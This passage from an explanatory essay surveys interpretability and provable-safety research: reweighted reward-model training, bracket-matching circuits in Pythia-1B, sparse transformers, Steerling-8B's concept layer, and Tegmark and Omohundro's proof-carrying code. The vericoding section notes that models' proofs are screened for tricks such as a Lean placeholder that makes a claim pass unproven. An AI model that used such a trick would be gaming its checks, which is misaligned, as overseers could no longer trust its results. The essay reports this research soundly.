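| Original | 31.0% |
| Extra strings meant to make the nesting rule more complex | 0.4% |
| Extra strings meant to make the counting rule more complex | 49.7% |

Both changes moved the models in the intended direction. However, the strings in the last row lowered the coefficients of both the counting rule and the nesting rule, with a much larger drop for the nesting rule. Wang and Murfet suggest that the method's linear approximation may be inaccurate for changes this large.

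Many of the researchers now work at Resolution, which Timaeus's leaders founded with members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. Resolution describes its main funding in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train a language model to give better ones. The reward model had 9 billion weights and gave higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. They reweighted its 74,508 training comparisons and retrained it.

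Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent on hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is the longer or more formatted one. It fell from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent on easy ones, where style favours the right answer, and overall accuracy barely changed. The gain on hard comparisons was 36 points for chat but only 0.3 for programming. The same benchmark defined the target and guided the choice of settings, so these figures probably overstate how well the method would work elsewhere. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on a second benchmark, which also informed the choice of settings.

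One serious side effect was that accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent on easy comparisons in which the model should prefer a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. Because each training comparison has its own weight, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause in the data. They traced much of the drop to a small class of comparisons with short, rejected refusals, and confirmed this with a further experiment. The same comparison weights also reduced the bias in models from the same family with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters.

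### A test on Pythia-1B

Timaeus said in its review of 2024 that scaling its techniques to models with billions of weights had eliminated its main concerns about tractability. Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, found reasons for more caution when they studied Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, at 154 points in training. They used interventions to find a circuit of 26 components that matches brackets, then compared it with the geometry of all 144 attention heads and MLPs.

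The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. Pulling the weights back strongly enough to prevent this made the estimate almost uninformative about the loss. Ji and colleagues therefore measured only with settings that preserved the predictions. At the end of training, the estimates ranked components similarly to the effect of removing each one, with a correlation of 0.64, but on natural text containing brackets the correlation was only 0.16.

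During training, changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in the effect of removing it, typically at 0.51. The correlation was almost as high, at 0.50, when each component's curvature was compared with the median effect across all components, so much of the agreement reflects a trend shared by the whole model. An estimate of how many directions the data constrain was more specific to each component, but it hardly tracked the growth of the circuit's own components, which grew stronger mainly along directions that were already constrained.

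Their measurements also raise the question of whether the theory adds much to ordinary curvature. At one setting, the correction for everything beyond curvature was typically 0.03 per cent of the estimate. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer, by contrast, the coefficient showed clear stages that standard curvature statistics did not. The difference could come from the models or from how far each sampler moved, and one task on one large model is not enough evidence to determine the cause.

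### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The free-energy formula describes Bayesian learning, which covers all weight settings at once. Gradient descent instead follows a single path and may never reach the region with the lowest free energy. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the match between Bayesian learning and gradient descent is an unproven hypothesis with some supporting evidence.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) takes a more modest approach, treating the neighbourhood of each saved set of weights as its own Bayesian model. Researchers can then use the coefficient and susceptibilities as measurements without assuming that gradient descent behaves like Bayesian learning, but they can no longer use the formula to predict which solution training will reach.

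The coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network is rarely at one during training. If the sampler finds weights with lower loss nearby, the estimate can be negative, which is impossible for a true coefficient. Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training when the sampler is pulled strongly enough toward the network's current weights, though a strong pull also makes the estimate depend more on the sampler's settings.

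The best evidence for the stronger claim comes from the bracket experiment, in which ordinary gradient descent moved towards the rule whose relative complexity had fallen. That experiment used small transformers and only two competing rules. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the approach to networks that learn from rewards, replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward.

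## Replacing the network with something easier to check

Most of the methods so far analyze a trained network as it is. Some argue that, where the stakes are high, people should not rely on explanations of an opaque model. They could instead train a model that people can read, or use networks only to discover knowledge and then deploy that knowledge as ordinary code with a proof attached.

### A rule list for the courts

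The best-known case for readable models is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Rudin's main argument is that if a simple explanation were completely faithful to a model, matching it on every input, it could replace the model. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and a judge or doctor usually can't tell whether the case at hand is one of them.

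Rudin's example was COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is a trade secret and can draw on more than 130 facts about a person. Rudin compared it with a list of rules that a program had learned from Florida records:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
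3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reported that these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone can apply them by hand and notice if a clerk has entered the wrong age. A defendant can also challenge the rules themselves, for instance by objecting that the first one applies to every 20-year-old man, whatever his record.

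Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. Many models usually fit the same data about equally well, so there is a good chance that one is simple. This is plausible for a table with columns such as age and prior offences. For language, nobody has found a list of rules that performs nearly as well as a neural network, so two recent attempts keep the network and change how it is built or trained.

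### Transformers with few connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) trains small language models in which most weights are exactly zero. After every training step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The fraction it keeps shrinks during training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A unit with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many other units, so sparsity favors representing each concept in its own place.

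The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with a similar loss. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance. The hand-built XOR network would have failed this deletion test, because deleting one of its perfect circuits did not change its output.

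The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One unit responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark, then copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the text so far and treats a high average as a nested list. Suppose two of the first ten tokens are opening brackets, giving an average of 0.2, while a flat list of the same length gives 0.1. A threshold of 0.15 separates the two. But once the nested list has grown to 20 tokens with no more opening brackets, its average is also 0.1, and the circuit treats it as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in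 the complete model. Dense models of similar ability also failed on very long lists. The successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than the circuit's small size, because it concerned inputs that nobody had used to find the explanation.

They examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead asked how many individual weights have a short description. They removed one MLP weight at a time, recorded where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules for when that weight matters.

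When removing a weight raises the loss, a rule passes only if restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least three-quarters of the rise, and restoring it only where the rule does not apply undoes at most a quarter. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text.

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
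| Sparse Python model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same design, same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia with 70 million weights (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed. But this method still can't find a short description for most nonzero weights. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

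Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, for both training and use, and they don't expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier. Making the models larger improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

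Because sparse models are inefficient, researchers have also trained one alongside a dense model, with learned translations between the activations of the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks worked less well. This approach is promising, but it gives up on replacing the dense model. The sparse model becomes another post-hoc explanation, and somebody has to test whether it is faithful.

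### A layer of named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, leave most of the transformer alone and constrain its last step. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion weights and comes from the company Guide Labs. In an ordinary transformer, the final activations go straight to an output layer, which gives every possible token a score. Steerling first splits these activations into three parts:

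final activations = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has its own learned direction, and the network computes how active the concept is at each position. Because the output layer is linear, the score of any token is the exact sum of contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder. If the token "goal" scores 9, 5 points might come from a concept named "football", 3 from unnamed concepts and 1 from the remainder. Deleting the football concept just before the output layer would lower the score by exactly 5.

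The sum is exact because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. It would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless and the remainder accounted for the whole output. To guard against this, Madsen and colleagues randomly suppress the remainder during training and add penalties that push information into the concepts. By their measure, concepts account for 87.6 per cent of the contributions to the output. But this figure includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones by three to one, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction a person could interpret.

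To produce the names, the researchers used language models to tag 44 million passages of text and grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained a classifier to label the whole training set, about 11 billion passages. In a small study, people rated how well each name fitted the words typical of its concept. The names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written and 2.72 for the names of similar concepts. Even a good name can be incomplete. If the concept "sports" also carries information about gender, a reader will misunderstand an explanation that uses it, even if the numbers are correct.

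Steerling also offers a better-founded heat map of which words matter. The model is trained to fill in masked words, so the heat map measures each word's importance by comparing it with a mask. Most heat maps for language models compare the word with something that never appeared in training, such as a list of zeros. A third tool finds training passages that resemble an output, though the resemblance doesn't show that a passage caused the output.

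None of these tools explains how the earlier layers computed that a concept was present, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that they do. Steerling's concepts summarize only the last step of a decision, so a reader cannot follow the whole decision as they can with Rudin's rules.

If the model uses these concepts, pushing its activations along a concept's direction should bring that concept into the text. After the main training run, this often failed, and roughly a third of concepts never became active at any strength. Further training the model specifically to respond to such pushes raised the presence of the intended concept from 1.07 to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2. Much of the control therefore seems to come from this extra training, not from the design alone.

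### What the concept layer costs

The concept layer takes up only about 4 per cent of Steerling's weights. Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computation, and found that the layer reduced ability slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. The comparison is fair because each pair shared its data and basic design, but the estimates have wide margins of error, and nobody trained an 8-billion-weight model without the layer as a control.

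At full size, the only comparison is with other companies' models, all of which used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

| Average benchmark score | Steerling-8B | Other open models of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 51.6% | 48.2–67.3% |
| After instruction tuning | 33.6% | 27.9–55.4% |

Before instruction tuning (training to follow requests), Steerling is about 10 per cent below the others' average, and afterwards it is about 26 per cent below. These gaps could come from the concept layer, from less training or from different data. One trial does suggest that relying only on concepts reduces ability. The researchers tried removing the remainder so that the concepts would account for the whole output, but the model lost so much ability that they kept the remainder. All the models in the table are also far behind the best ones of late 2026, so it is unclear whether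 a frontier model could work this way.

### Keeping the knowledge and discarding the network

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, take the second route. They consider the insides of language models far too messy for easy proofs, and expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. They propose three steps:

1. Use AI to discover algorithms and knowledge.
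2. Use AI to turn these into code that carries a proof that it meets a specification.
3. Build computers that refuse to run code without such a proof.

The third step is meant to prevent misuse as well as accidents. In one example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus. The design software, the chips it runs on, the machine that makes the DNA and the drones that spread the virus would each require a proof of safety before operating, so the plot could fail at any stage.

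The proposal depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof checker written in only 300 lines of Python. People would have to trust the checker, but an untrusted AI system could write the code and the proof, because a faulty proof would fail the check.

There are two ways to turn a network into code. One is to extract the algorithm from the network's insides, as when MIPS converted a recurrent adder to Python (Tegmark, *Provably Safe AI*, talk, December 2023). The other is to ask a capable AI system to write the program. Tegmark relies mainly on the second way in a 2025 talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, and conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can export as code. He supports this with an analogy to cats, which can't write down anything they know, and people, who can turn a modest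 fraction of their knowledge into programs.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, gives a more general version. Its framework requires a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is right. The proof may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

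The aircraft networks show why the world model, the specification and the verifier all matter. Katz and colleagues had specifications and a verifier but no world model. Such a model would describe how quickly each aircraft can turn, how long the drone may take to respond and how wrong its sensors may be. The specification could then be that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other. The controller could still be a neural network, if the verifier can handle it.

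In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop this approach, directed by Dalrymple. The plan was to use AI to help people build world models and proofs, and to test them on practical problems such as running electricity grids.

### AI-written code with proofs

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested how well language models can write a program and its proof from a specification alone. One of their tasks is binary addition. The specification amounts to this:

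if a and b contain only 0s and 1s, then add(a, b) contains only 0s and 1s, and value(add(a, b)) = value(a) + value(b)

Here "value" means the number the bits represent. The specification fixes the answer but doesn't mention carries, so the model has to find a method and prove that it works. Without the last condition, a program that always returned 0 would pass.

The model receives a file with gaps where the code and the proof should go. A program checks the model's answer for known tricks, such as a placeholder that makes the Lean language accept a claim without proof, and then runs the verifier. If verification fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually with a limit of five attempts. The success rates were 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean.

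*AlgoVeri* (2026), another benchmark, explains that Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while a Lean proof is a sequence of commands that guide the prover. The three sets of problems also differed, so the gap between the success rates is not due to language alone. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny code correct, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

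These results are from September 2025, and current models would presumably do much better. The tasks were also small, and most required only a single function. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses a more realistic test, Dalek Bench, in which a model must complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing code repository.

Progress in mathematics suggests how far proof-writing has come. The Lean community certified the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for a person to check by reading, but a computer can check every step. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro called writing the code and writing the proof the "two really hard steps". Neither looks like the main obstacle any more, at least for software that people can specify.

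Better provers strengthen the case for replacing networks more than the case for verifying them. Even a better prover cannot prove a false claim or find a short proof where none exists, and short proofs about large networks often don't exist if Gross and colleagues are right about structureless noise. But an AI system that writes its own program can choose one that is easy to prove correct. Bursuc and colleagues let their models do this by revising the code whenever they got stuck on the proof.

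The Riemann hypothesis was also an unusually convenient target, because its statement fits in one sentence and has stood since 1859. People only need to confirm that the Lean version of that sentence is correct, and the computer can check the 17 million lines. Most claims about the safety of an AI system are longer and less settled.

### Who checks the specification

Specifications are sometimes wrong even for small programs. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of theirs by hand and found that a handful had trivial solutions. Some had lost a condition when a language model translated them from one language to another, and others were already incomplete before translation. A verifier accepts the trivial program in either case.

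Broader safety properties are much harder to write down. To specify that a system must never help terrorists spread a virus, someone would have to define "help", "terrorist" and "virus" in terms of the system's inputs and outputs. An AI system could draft the definitions, but people would then have to trust it at the one step that no proof covers. If the draft ran to thousands of pages of mathematics, it might be no easier to understand than the original network.

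Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification and AI to help them complete it. They would also start with properties that are easier to define, such as the requirement that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Supporters add that many rules can be reused across programs, since almost every program should be free of certain memory errors. A rule for a DNA synthesis machine can list forbidden sequences without having to define terrorism.

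This is a good answer for computer security, where a proof could eliminate whole classes of faults that attackers now exploit. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so the break-in would not violate the specification. Similarly, a list of forbidden sequences does not cover a dangerous virus that nobody has thought of. Tegmark says his team is working to verify the messaging app Signal. That will be a more demanding test than a benchmark, because security experts can look for attacks that the specification does not cover.

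### Whether the world model is accurate

A proof about the physical world is only as reliable as the model it assumes. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a collision to one in a billion, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something that matters, such as ice on a sensor. The proof gives almost no assurance in that case, which accounts for most of the overall risk.

A proof that hardware cannot run forbidden code would apply only to a description of the hardware. An attacker who damages the chip or interferes with its power supply may make it do something the description does not allow. Tegmark and Omohundro write as if proof could remove this uncertainty when they argue that compliant hardware would make it physically impossible to run forbidden code.

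The framework of world model, specification and verifier at least makes the assumption explicit, so others can test it. Its supporters also say that a world model can include uncertainty, for example by covering several theories of how the surroundings behave. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge. This should work for a power grid, where engineers know the equations and a backup can take over in time. It is less convincing for a system that talks to millions of people, because nobody has an accurate model of how they will react, and some harms would be hard to detect or reverse.

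### Skills that nobody can write as code

A specification for recognising dogs in photographs would have to state, for every possible grid of pixels, whether it shows a dog. Nobody knows how to write one, and the best available definition is a trained network. Proving that a program agrees with the network would therefore show only that the program copies the network, including its mistakes. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that machine-learned translators and chatbots do better than any that people know how to program.

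Their main answer is that future AI will be able to extract such skills, as Tegmark's conjecture predicts. The evidence so far comes from much simpler tasks, and even there MIPS failed on some problems where the network stored a continuous quantity. Vision depends heavily on such quantities. Tegmark also suggests that most of a language model's weights store facts, which engineers could move to a database, leaving a small set of algorithms to verify. This may work for capital cities and birthdays, but recognising a dog or judging whether a witness is lying does not seem to be a list of facts or a short algorithm.

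Another approach is to keep the network and check what it proposes. Tegmark and Omohundro say that even an inscrutable system could be required to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. This avoids translating the network, and it suits tasks where a good result is easy to recognise. A checker can confirm that a flight path stays clear of other aircraft without knowing how a network found it. It can't check a diagnosis or advice this way, because assessing them takes the same kind of judgement as producing them.

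The first step of the plan, discovering new knowledge, means training and running powerful networks that would have no safety proofs. Computers that run only proven code would block them. The researchers would therefore need an exception for training and some way to contain a network they do not yet understand.

Tegmark compares the plan to spaceflight. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a better way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask for the algorithm in writing and verify it rather than put him at the controls. The comparison works because a guidance algorithm can be written down and engineers can state where the rocket should go. Neither is possible yet for medical or legal judgement.
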